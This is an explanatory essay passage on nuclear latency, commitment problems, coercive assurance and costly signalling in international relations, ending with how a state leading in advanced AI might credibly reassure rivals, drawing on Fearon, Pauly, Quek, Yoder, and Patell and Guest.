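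The model also leaves out false alarms, since its observer may miss a programme but never sees one that isn't there. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was buying aluminium tubes that turned out to be for rockets. Such false alarms were part of the reason for the war, and some officials spoke as though they already had proof.

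The most serious objection is about motive. Ahsan Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues that American leaders wanted to demonstrate their power after the September 11 attacks. If he is right, the United States might have invaded even a fully transparent Iraq, and the uncertainty was more of a justification than a cause. The model explains how uncertainty could reasonably have led a government to attack an unarmed Iraq, but it can't establish that this was why the United States did.

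### How unbuilt weapons can deter

Iraq had given up its programme but could not convince others that it had. The uncertainty is different for a state with nuclear latency, because outsiders know it could build a bomb but not whether it will.

The hardest part of building a bomb is getting the fissile material. A state can enrich uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both technologies also have civilian uses. Fuhrmann treats an active enrichment or reprocessing programme as the sign of serious latency, and describes three ways in which it might deter an attack. A state can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, as the Shah of Iran hinted in 1974. It can threaten to build and use one during a war. Or it can get so close to having a bomb that enemies wonder whether it already has one.

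All of these threats have weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may hope to win the war or destroy the plants first. Building a bomb is expensive and invites sanctions, which makes the threat hard to believe over a minor dispute such as a brief intrusion into a state's airspace. The threat may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to work best for a state that can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake and shows restraint. Restraint matters because a threat to arm is useless if the other side thinks the state will arm anyway. But a state that convinces everyone it has no bomb can no longer deter them by leaving them unsure whether it has one.

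Fuhrmann's talk *Influence Without Arms* (2024) reports a statistical test of these ideas. With assistants and nuclear engineers, he identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He then measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them acquired the technology. He used comparison pairs to estimate what would have happened otherwise. When the programme was restrained, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike, and the effect lasted at least six years. They became 10 to 32 per cent less alike when the acquiring state was racing for a bomb.

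Similar voting is weak evidence that a state is safe, but Fuhrmann also finds that states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises and were able to deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. States with unrestrained programmes faced a significant risk of preventive attack, and their programmes led to arms races.

A harder problem is identifying restraint at the time. In an article for War on the Rocks, Fuhrmann argues that a nuclear programme can still count as restrained if the state has flirted with the nuclear option, provided it has no dedicated weapons programme. Researchers can apply that test years later using archives, but a rival has to guess, and in Debs and Monteiro's model that guess causes the war. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence for restraint that others can see than for restraint in general.

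The danger of attack is real, but a latent state's risk of being bombed in any given year is difficult to estimate from the historical record. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants. Another of Fuhrmann's studies, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Several of those were Allied raids on one heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, when the Allies were already at war with Germany.

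A programme's visibility also matters. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Each would have needed about the same time to build a bomb, and Belgium might have finished first. But Argentina was working on fissile material, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, so other governments worried about an Argentine bomb and paid little attention to a Belgian one. Observers seem to have responded to what a state was doing with its capability as well as to the capability itself.

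### Latency as a bargaining chip

Some states use latency to get concessions as well as to prevent attacks. Japan threatened to keep an unrestricted civil nuclear programme while it was pressing the United States to return Okinawa. In the early 1990s North Korea threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless Washington provided energy assistance. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that such a state must make it believable both that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will not build one if its demands are met.

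It is hard for a state to make both its threat to build nuclear weapons and its promise not to build them believable. A state with a few research reactors can easily promise restraint, but its threat is weak. Once it has a stockpile of plutonium, its threat is strong, but others may doubt that any deal will stop it. Volpe concludes that bargaining power peaks in between, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. Beyond that point, the state has to do more to prove that it will stop, and the concessions it gets in return may no longer be worth it.

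Volpe uses historical case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and finds the peak in about the same place in all three. That is encouraging for the theory because these states had very different relations with Washington. But three cases can't give a success rate, and all of them involve bargaining with the United States. In his book *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Volpe acknowledges that the tactic worked for some states and failed for many others. The book covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, according to New Books Network's summary.

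Volpe thinks that once a state can make fissile material, it becomes very difficult for it to reassure other states. Fuhrmann is more hopeful, because the state can still join and obey the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, refrain from work on explosives and avoid preparing a test site. Japan is good evidence for Fuhrmann's view, while Iran is closer to what Volpe would expect.

### Japan, Germany and Iran

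A 1999 American intelligence assessment estimated that Japan could make at least a crude nuclear device within a year. Fuhrmann notes that other estimates range from under six months to two years. Some Japanese officials value this capability. In his talk, Fuhrmann quotes a former defence minister who called it a tacit nuclear deterrent, and an unnamed defence official who expected Japan to start building weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil. Germany can also produce fissile material. Yet Fuhrmann (2026) writes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that few if any foreign observers think Germany, Japan or the Netherlands is currently running a crash weapons programme.

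Iran hoped for similar protection. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered producing nuclear fuel, attacking it would be foolhardy. Fuhrmann gave reasons to think Rafsanjani might be right: a state with working enrichment plants has usually spread them out, may have hidden others and can rebuild what it loses. One Iranian enrichment plant lies about 300 feet under a mountain.

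Israel and the United States attacked anyway, in a 12-day bombing campaign in June 2025 that destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. That March, American intelligence officials had told Congress they did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Israel's government took a more alarming view, and Iran had given it evidence for that view by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade and well beyond what ordinary power reactors need. If the American assessment was right, Iran met Fuhrmann's test of having no dedicated weapons programme, but too few of its adversaries believed this would last.

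The bombing reduced Iran's capability and made it harder for outsiders to know what was left. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Iran was at war again in 2026, and in November the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The same month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access and warned that its stock of enriched uranium remained unverified, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

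In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the chance of detection has fallen. If it dropped from 60 to 20 per cent, a search that found nothing would lower an initial suspicion of 30 per cent only to about 26 per cent, instead of 15. An attack can therefore set a programme back by years and still leave the attacker with stronger grounds for attacking again.

Friendship with Washington explains only part of the difference between these countries. South Korea was an American ally in the 1970s, yet when it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the American ambassador wanted to warn it that the whole security relationship was at stake. Japan and Germany have also been inspected for decades, and neither is known to have tried to build a bomb since 1945. Iran, by contrast, concealed major enrichment sites, and Fuhrmann traces its efforts to give the programme a military purpose back to its war with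 Iraq.

So governments do not always treat capability in reserve as a threat. If an observer began with a 1 per cent suspicion of Japan and a 30 per cent suspicion of Iran, and equally good searches found nothing in either country, its suspicion would fall to 0.4 per cent for Japan and 15 per cent for Iran. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would treat only Iran as a threat. Japan's position depends on the initial suspicion staying low, and it might not if Japan expelled its inspectors, even if it built nothing new.

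## Why a promise of future restraint is hard to believe

A government that knew exactly what weapons its neighbour had and what the neighbour's leaders wanted might still start a war, even if the neighbour preferred peace. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how this could be rational.

Wars are expensive, so Fearon asks why two governments don't agree on whatever a war would probably produce, without fighting. One reason is that each side may hide its strength or exaggerate its determination to get better terms. That difficulty would disappear if each knew the other's true strength and determination. Another reason is that one side may be better off breaking the agreement later, when nobody can make it keep its word. This is a *commitment problem*, and it can arise even when neither side is hiding anything.

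### The commitment problem

Suppose two states share an oilfield that earns 100 in each of four periods. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take all the income from then on. The two are equally strong today, but one is growing stronger, and from the second period the other would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. Both states know all of this.

If the declining side fights now, it has an even chance of winning 400, which is worth 190 after subtracting 10 for the war's losses. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period. After that, fighting would give it only a 10 per cent chance of winning the remaining 300, which is worth 20 after the same losses. It would therefore settle for about 20, and the rising side has no reason to offer more. Peace is worth at most about 120 to the declining side, so it fights.

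An even split would have given each of them 200, which is 10 more than either expects from war. The rising side can promise this, and may mean it. But keeping the promise would require leaving its neighbour 150 over the last three periods, when it could get away with leaving 20. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack.

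In the example, as in Fearon's model, the rising side dictates terms once it is strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a rising side could credibly offer under any kind of bargaining. The rising side could expect 90 per cent of 300, less 10, from fighting in the second period, so it would never accept less than 260. That leaves 40 for its neighbour, or 140 with the whole of the first period added, still well short of 190.

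Powell's general condition is that war breaks out when the rising side's gain in what it can secure by force exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, that gain is 70, from 190 to 260, and the saving is only 20. The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In the table, the declining side's chance of winning still falls to 10 per cent, but in steps.

| Period | Declining side's chance of winning | What fighting from then on is worth to it | What it gets in that period to keep the peace |
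|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 190 | 80 |
| 2 | 40% | 110 | 70 |
| 3 | 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The payments add up to 190, so the declining side does as well as it would by fighting, and the rising side keeps 210. Neither has to trust a promise, because in each period the payment plus the value of fighting in the next period equals the value of fighting now.

Raising the losses from war helps less than one might expect. If each side lost 30 instead of 10 by fighting, war now would be worth 170 to the declining side. But its neighbour could also demand more from it later, so peace would be worth only 100, and fighting would still be better by 70. The declining side prefers peace only if it would lose more than 100 by fighting.

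A penalty for breaking promises would work better. The rising side could give its neighbour everything at stake in the first period and promise it 90 of the next 300, which would match the 190 the neighbour expects from war. Breaking that promise later would gain the rising side 70. If the rising side were sure to lose more than 70 as a result, perhaps in trade, the neighbour could believe the promise.

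Fearon's main historical example is Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. German leaders expected Russian power to keep growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, possibly endangering Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia had reason to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

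Powell draws the lesson from the 1930s that better knowledge of an adversary's intentions can make a state more willing to fight. British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned that he wanted more than they would ever concede, they became more willing to fight.

The theory probably explains fewer wars than its logic implies. A fall from 50 to 10 per cent between one period and the next is extreme, and economic growth rarely changes the balance between two large states that fast. A new weapon might, but in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming, a state may decide not to build the weapon if it expects an attack. The commitment problem is most serious when a state's rise is sudden and the state cannot or will not stop it.

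### The assurance dilemma

A state that uses a threat to make a demand must also promise not to carry out the threat if the other side complies. "Dismantle your centrifuges or we will bomb them" is useless unless the other side believes that dismantling them would prevent the bombing. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this promise *coercive assurance*. The book develops an argument from his 2024 article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* and is about why such promises so often fail.

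The *assurance dilemma* is that steps which make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. If a government moves bombers within range, its target has more reason to think that it will attack if refused, but also that it has already decided to attack. The government could reassure the target by sending the bombers home, but that would weaken the threat. Pauly thinks this helps explain why strong states are surprisingly bad at coercion. By different counts, American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time.

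In the oilfield example, the declining side worried that peace would leave it weaker. Pauly's targets have a more immediate worry, that they will give in and suffer the punishment anyway. Sometimes they are right because the threat was never sincere. Japan kept diplomats negotiating in Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. A sincere government may also punish a target that complies, for at least three reasons:

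- It has several demands and attaches the same punishment to all of them. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving way over nuclear weapons in the 1980s, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue.
- It does not control everyone who can punish the target. An ally may attack, or a legislature may refuse to lift sanctions.
- It learns something from the concession that makes it angrier or more suspicious. A state that confesses to a secret laboratory invites questions about others.

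Pauly's remedies follow from these. A government can attach a separate punishment to each demand, keep potential spoilers out of the bargaining, and show the target how much the government already knows, so that a confession would reveal little new.

A promise can be hard to believe even when it is made in good faith. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in return for five detained Americans. Iran freed the prisoners in September, and the money went to Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. The American officials who made the deal may have intended to honour it, but that would give an Iranian official little reason to trust the next one.

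Pauly cites Iraqi records showing that Iraq's concessions before 2003 tended to match what it thought the inspectors already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe that the sanctions would never end, and told his advisers that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If that was the choice, he had no reason to cooperate.

### Libya and Iran

Libya is Pauly's best evidence that a believable threat may not be enough. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed the country and hit one of Muammar Qaddafi's homes. Qaddafi could no longer doubt that the United States would use force, yet his nuclear programme continued. Pauly thinks this was because the United States appeared to want him removed, and no concession would have satisfied that aim. In 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing all 259 people on board, and the victims'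 families became a powerful lobby against any deal.

In 1998 the United States and Britain began to separate their demands on Libya. United Nations sanctions would end if it handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would remain until it dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, the UN suspended its sanctions, and secret talks began the next month.

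The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American threats more frightening, but Qaddafi responded by expanding the nuclear programme. The invasion of Iraq and the capture of Hussein led him to ask for more assurance that he would not be next. British and American officials kept people who might derail the talks out of them. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had supplied Libya's centrifuges. Qaddafi agreed to give up the programme in 2003.

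Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs in 2003, and the usual explanation is that the invasion of Iraq scared Gaddafi into it. Threats and assurances both increased that year, so the agreement alone doesn't show which mattered more. Pauly's stronger evidence is that Libya continued the programs after 1986 and again after 2001, when it faced credible threats but received little assurance. The account of the final talks relies heavily on American and British participants, who have reason to credit their own diplomacy.

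In 2011, eight years after Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him. Pauly counts this as breaking the bargain. The overthrow is a bad precedent for anyone asking a state to disarm, although the programme might not have saved Qaddafi. Libya had been trying to get a bomb since the 1970s, and one uranium plant whose parts arrived in 1986 sat unassembled until 1998.

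Iran nevertheless made a deal in 2015, accepting limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection. Pauly again finds an effort to make the promise believable, as Barack Obama's administration kept Iran's missiles and foreign policy out of the negotiations, separated the nuclear sanctions from others, and worked to limit how far Congress could interfere with lifting them. Israel was the most dangerous spoiler, and by Pauly's account Iran negotiated only after an Israeli attack no longer seemed likely. If threats mattered most, Iran should have negotiated earlier, while an attack still seemed likely.

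An earlier Iranian decision fits the theory less well. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon while the American army next door threatened it and nobody tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial, and that a target will accept a weaker assurance when the threatened punishment is severe. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if a frightened target gives in without assurance, one can always say that it needed very little.

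Obama's negotiators could separate demands and manage people trying to wreck the nuclear agreement with Iran, but they could not bind his successor, Donald Trump. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and bombed Iran's nuclear plants seven years later.

### Power and a record of restraint

A state that has kept its past promises might find it easier to get new ones believed. Historical cases can't separate the effect of such a record from everything else about a state, so Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) ran a survey experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They expected power to make a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. They also expected a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of not demanding more from those who gave in, to make its assurances more believable without weakening its threats.

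In March 2018, researchers asked 1,028 Americans to read about a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens American forces in the region if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

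Respondents then acted as advisers and rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces anyway if the United States gave in. They also chose a response on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
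|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | up 0.40 | down 0.18 | down 0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | no clear change | up 0.34 | down 0.29 |

The results fit the theory. A single episode of good behaviour was enough for reputation to have an effect, and in one estimate it made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. China's extra power also made respondents less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that the United States fails at coercion because it is so powerful. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the balance could reverse for a state whose threats everyone already believes, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

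The stakes were also limited. The respondents were ordinary Americans deciding about islands that the United States did not claim. One possible answer allowed for a conflict with more than 100 American deaths, but nothing in the story threatened the country's survival. An official whose country might not survive a broken promise would probably want more than one good precedent.

A reputation for restraint is evidence about a state's type. That evidence alone cannot solve a commitment problem, because the problem can arise even when a state's type is known, as it was for the rising side in the oilfield example. Cebul and colleagues point out that reputation helps in that case only if the state values its reputation more than what it would gain by breaking its word. In the example, the reputation would have to be worth more than 70.

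### Reassuring rivals about powerful AI

A country that got far ahead in AI might have to promise future restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what the United States could do about the problem.

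Patell and Guest consider AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers think that if only one country had such systems, it could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible. But a rival that believed it was might attack first, so they ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

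American companies are building these systems, so a government promise would cover only part of what rivals fear. Rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest name two difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that penalties that look heavy today may look trivial after a great gain in power. In the oilfield example, a penalty of just over 70 made the promise believable. If AI instead made each of the last three periods worth 1,000, no matter who controlled the income, fighting now would be worth 1,540 to the declining side, and the penalty would have to exceed 1,150. The penalty might also be harder to impose. States usually punish a broken promise by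 refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a country that no longer needed their help.

The *type shift problem* is that intentions may change once domination is possible. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or they may stay and come to want more. A state's past restraint is weak evidence of how it would act then, because no government has ever held that much power. An observer might put the chance of a peaceful neighbour turning aggressive at 2 per cent a year, but would have to guess how much that chance rises when aggression carries almost no risk.

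These difficulties affect some signals more than others. Patell and Guest think full reassurance may not be possible if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them. But they argue that real rivals are much less certain. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. The United States then only needs to keep rivals' estimate of the danger below the point at which they would attack.

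Some arithmetic shows why this is a good reply. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 6 per cent danger. If the rival's threshold for attacking is 5 per cent, a measure that lowers the chance of use from 30 to 20 per cent reduces the danger to 4 per cent and may prevent a war. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same measure would leave the danger at 20 per cent, still above the threshold.

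Doubt about whether a rival will rise can help prevent war even in a pure commitment problem. If the declining side in the original oilfield example sees only a 30 per cent chance that its rival will rise, peace can be worth up to 204 to it, and it has no reason to fight. It prefers war only if it puts that chance above about 42 per cent.

But the doubt may not last. AI progress could settle whether a decisive advantage is possible and which country is likely to get it, without revealing how that country would use it. A rival that put the chance of such an advantage at 30 per cent this year might put it at 60 per cent next year and still be able to attack. Measures that reassured the rival at first would then no longer be enough.

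Reassurance depends on rivals doubting that a government will gain the advantage, but it can also reduce that doubt. If a government suddenly writes rules for weapons invented by AI, its rivals may think it expects to have some soon. If the measure in the example also raised the rival's estimate of the chance of a US advantage from 40 to 60 per cent, the danger would return to 6 per cent. Patell and Guest recognise this risk in changing the rules for secret weapons programmes, but expect the benefit to outweigh it because a rule change is only weak evidence of a decisive breakthrough.

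A threshold of 5 per cent is probably too low for a rival considering an attack on a nuclear power. In the earlier example of a preventive strike between nuclear powers, the risk of retaliation kept the threshold above 25 per cent. Lowering the rival's estimate of American hostility from 30 to 20 per cent could then be enough to prevent an attack, even if the rival had no other doubts. This makes modest reassurance more useful than the power shift problem suggests, provided that the rival's estimate is near those figures. Reassurance achieves little if the rival thinks that any country with so much power would probably abuse it.

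Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to hold only until they do. This would help most if the lead were short and stable. If AI systems were speeding up the leader's research, its rivals might fall further behind each year. The promise would then have to hold for longer, and rivals would be less and less able to punish the leader for breaking it.

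## Which costly signals can show peaceful intent

An aggressive actor can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one, so an observer learns little from a promise. An actor that wants to be believed can instead send a costly signal, which means making a sacrifice that it hopes an aggressive actor would not make. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, pulling back tanks was informative because peaceful neighbours were twice as likely to do it as aggressive ones. An ideal signal would be sent by every peaceful neighbour and no aggressive one.

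In what game theorists call a *separating equilibrium*, the benign type does better by sending the signal and the aggressive type does better by not sending it, so an observer can tell them apart. If both types do best by sending the same signal, they are *pooling*, and the observer's estimate of which type it faces doesn't change.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders *tie their hands* by making sure they will suffer if they break their word, usually by giving it in public so that voters or allies will punish them. They *sink costs* by spending something now that they can't get back, as when they mobilise troops.

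These two differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this leaves two more combinations. The sender incurs *installment costs* later, whatever it does. It incurs *reducible costs* at once, but can recover them by doing what it said it would.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four kinds of signal to AI. It was written less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and is now dated, but its examples still help to show what each kind might look like.

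| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | Vowing in public not to back down | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Mobilising troops | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres |
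| Reducible | Now | Yes, a sender that keeps its word recovers the cost | Building bomb shelters | Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret |

Most real signals combine more than one type. When the United States puts nuclear weapons in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for one base. Mobilising troops is a sunk cost, but it also improves a country's chances in a war and makes backing down embarrassing.

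A government that builds shelters loses the money if there is no war but suffers less if there is one, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. President Kennedy started a civil defence programme during the Berlin crisis of 1961, although it could have done little to improve the American position in battle. To show peaceful intent instead, the sender of a reducible-cost signal would have to get its money back by *not* attacking.

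Some of the AI examples fit their categories only loosely. A developer that makes its models easier to interpret will probably find them easier to improve and sell, whatever it intends to do with them. If an ill-intentioned developer would recover the cost as easily as a well-intentioned one, investing in interpretability is weak evidence of good intentions.

CSET also studied how companies signal through the release of language models, including the first version of Claude. Anthropic had the model in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back until another company had released something similar. The report classified the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue that it could not recover later. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since said that Anthropic feared starting an arms race, according to NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic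 had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he said in the same interview that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

The cost was real, and it is some evidence of what the company wanted in 2022. But it did not make it harder for the company to change its mind later. In February 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic was softening its central safety policy and would no longer pause development of potentially dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The delay in training its next model, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, likewise does not make it harder for the company to change course.

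### Why an aggressive actor will pay a fixed price

The kind of cost a signal carries matters more than its size. In an invented example, a benign actor gains 20 from being trusted, because its neighbour stops arming against it. An aggressive actor gains the same 20, plus another 50 from attacking its unprepared neighbour later, so trust is worth 70 to it.

If the signal has a fixed price of 15, the benign actor comes out 5 ahead and the aggressive one 55 ahead, so both pay. At a price of 25, only the aggressive actor pays. No fixed price would attract only the benign actor, and at any price between 20 and 70 an observer should take the signal as proof of bad intentions. Paying in installments instead of all at once makes no difference.

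A penalty that falls only on an attack works better. With a penalty of 40, the aggressive actor would still gain more by winning trust and then attacking (30) than by winning trust and keeping the peace (20). With a penalty of 60, it would gain only 10 by attacking, so it keeps the peace. Any penalty above 50 has this effect.

Such a penalty keeps the neighbour safe, but both types accept it and neither attacks, so the neighbour cannot tell which type it faces. This is called pooling. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. The penalty is a form of commitment, which for many purposes is more useful than a signal. A signal that reveals one government's type is little guide to the next government's, but a large enough penalty would also restrain an aggressive successor.

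For the penalty to reveal type as well, the aggressive actor must prefer being distrusted to being trusted and never attacking. That could happen if its army were useful even against a neighbour on its guard. Suppose it could seize something worth 30 from such a neighbour, and that being trusted and attacking later would bring it 70 more than that, before any penalty. If it were trusted and stayed peaceful, it would gain 20 but forgo the 30. With a penalty above 70, accepting would leave it worse off whether or not it attacked, so it would refuse, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

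Under the same assumption, cutting the army can distinguish a benign actor from an aggressive one. Suppose a cut deep enough to rule out an attack also leaves either actor more exposed to its other enemies, for an expected loss of 15. The benign actor gains 20 and loses 15, so it makes the cut. The aggressive actor doesn't, because it would lose another 30 by giving up the seizure, which the benign actor never valued.

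Patell and Guest use this kind of reasoning to rank the four kinds of cost for a country that might gain a decisive advantage from AI. They rank sunk and installment costs lowest because, in their models, neither can distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Any cost large enough to put off an aggressive state would put off a restrained one first. Tied hands could work in principle, but American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For instance, a country could hand assets to a third party and get them back only if it keeps its promise, so the penalty would not depend on public anger.

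This ranking is partly a practical judgement. Mathematically, tied hands and reducible costs succeed under the same condition, which is that the amount at risk is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain by attacking. Patell and Guest think a government could increase a deposit more easily than it could increase public anger. They concede that the power shift problem applies to deposits too, and that such an arrangement has little precedent.

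### Showing resolve is easier

Much of the research on costly signals is about how a state can convince an opponent that it is willing to fight. Fixed costs can work for this purpose, because the state that cares most about a disputed province gains most from being believed and so will spend more than a bluffer would. They don't work the same way for showing peaceful intent, because a state that is lying about its intent gains more from being believed than one that is telling the truth.

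Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds several other reasons why peaceful intent is harder to signal. An honest sender loses nothing by making a public threat, since it never expects to back down, so it can make the threat as binding as possible. An honest peaceful state, however, usually has to accept some danger to show its intent. Third countries may take advantage if it cuts its forces, and if its leader wins office by preaching pacifism, voters may object when the state needs to stand up to a different country.

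Money spent on showing resolve also tends to buy something useful. New tanks, for example, help a state that actually intends to fight, and this offsets their cost. Giving up money or power to show restraint seldom brings a state a similar benefit.

Whether audiences punish broken promises of restraint is uncertain. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punish broken promises less than broken threats, or not at all, and suggests that voters often prefer a leader who looks tough. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

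A rising state has more trouble showing peaceful intent because, while it is weak, it has good reason to cooperate whatever its long-term aims. Cooperation keeps stronger states from trying to stop its rise. This made China's behaviour in the early 2000s hard for Americans to interpret. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but it would have behaved in much the same way if it had wanted to. Signals of resolve, however, are more believable from a rising state. A rising state that doesn't care much about a dispute can back down and wait until it is stronger, so one that stands firm probably does care.

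Observers may also be unable to tell which of a state's aims its behaviour reflects. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, national identity, regional military power and control of shipping. Only the last two would matter much to the United States, so China has reason to stress the first two whatever its real motive. Nazi Germany similarly claimed in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. States bargaining openly have more reason to be frank about their priorities. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable.

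The assurance dilemma arises again when a state combines a demand with a promise of restraint, because the state has to look willing both to fight and to stop.

Yoder's comparison rests mainly on the signals that scholars have identified, and how often states use each kind is still an open empirical question. Yoder does think reassurance is possible. An observer could impose limited containment on a rising state however it behaves, so that it gains less by pretending to be friendly. Or the observer could pull back from a region and watch what the rising state does with its new freedom. But containment would also fall on benign states, and withdrawal might reward an aggressive one.

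### What people make of costly threats

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

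| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs made the threat more believable than a costless one. The increase for high installment costs was small enough to be chance, perhaps because people discount future costs. Low reducible costs also helped, but low costs of the other three kinds did no better than none, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

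Reducible costs look most effective partly because their ratings started low, which accounts for some of their large rise. A cost of 0 is the same signal whatever its name, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenarios must have affected people's answers, which makes comparisons between the rows unreliable. At the highest cost, tied hands and reducible costs scored almost the same, as expected, because in both cases X ends up 10 worse off by breaking its word than by keeping it.

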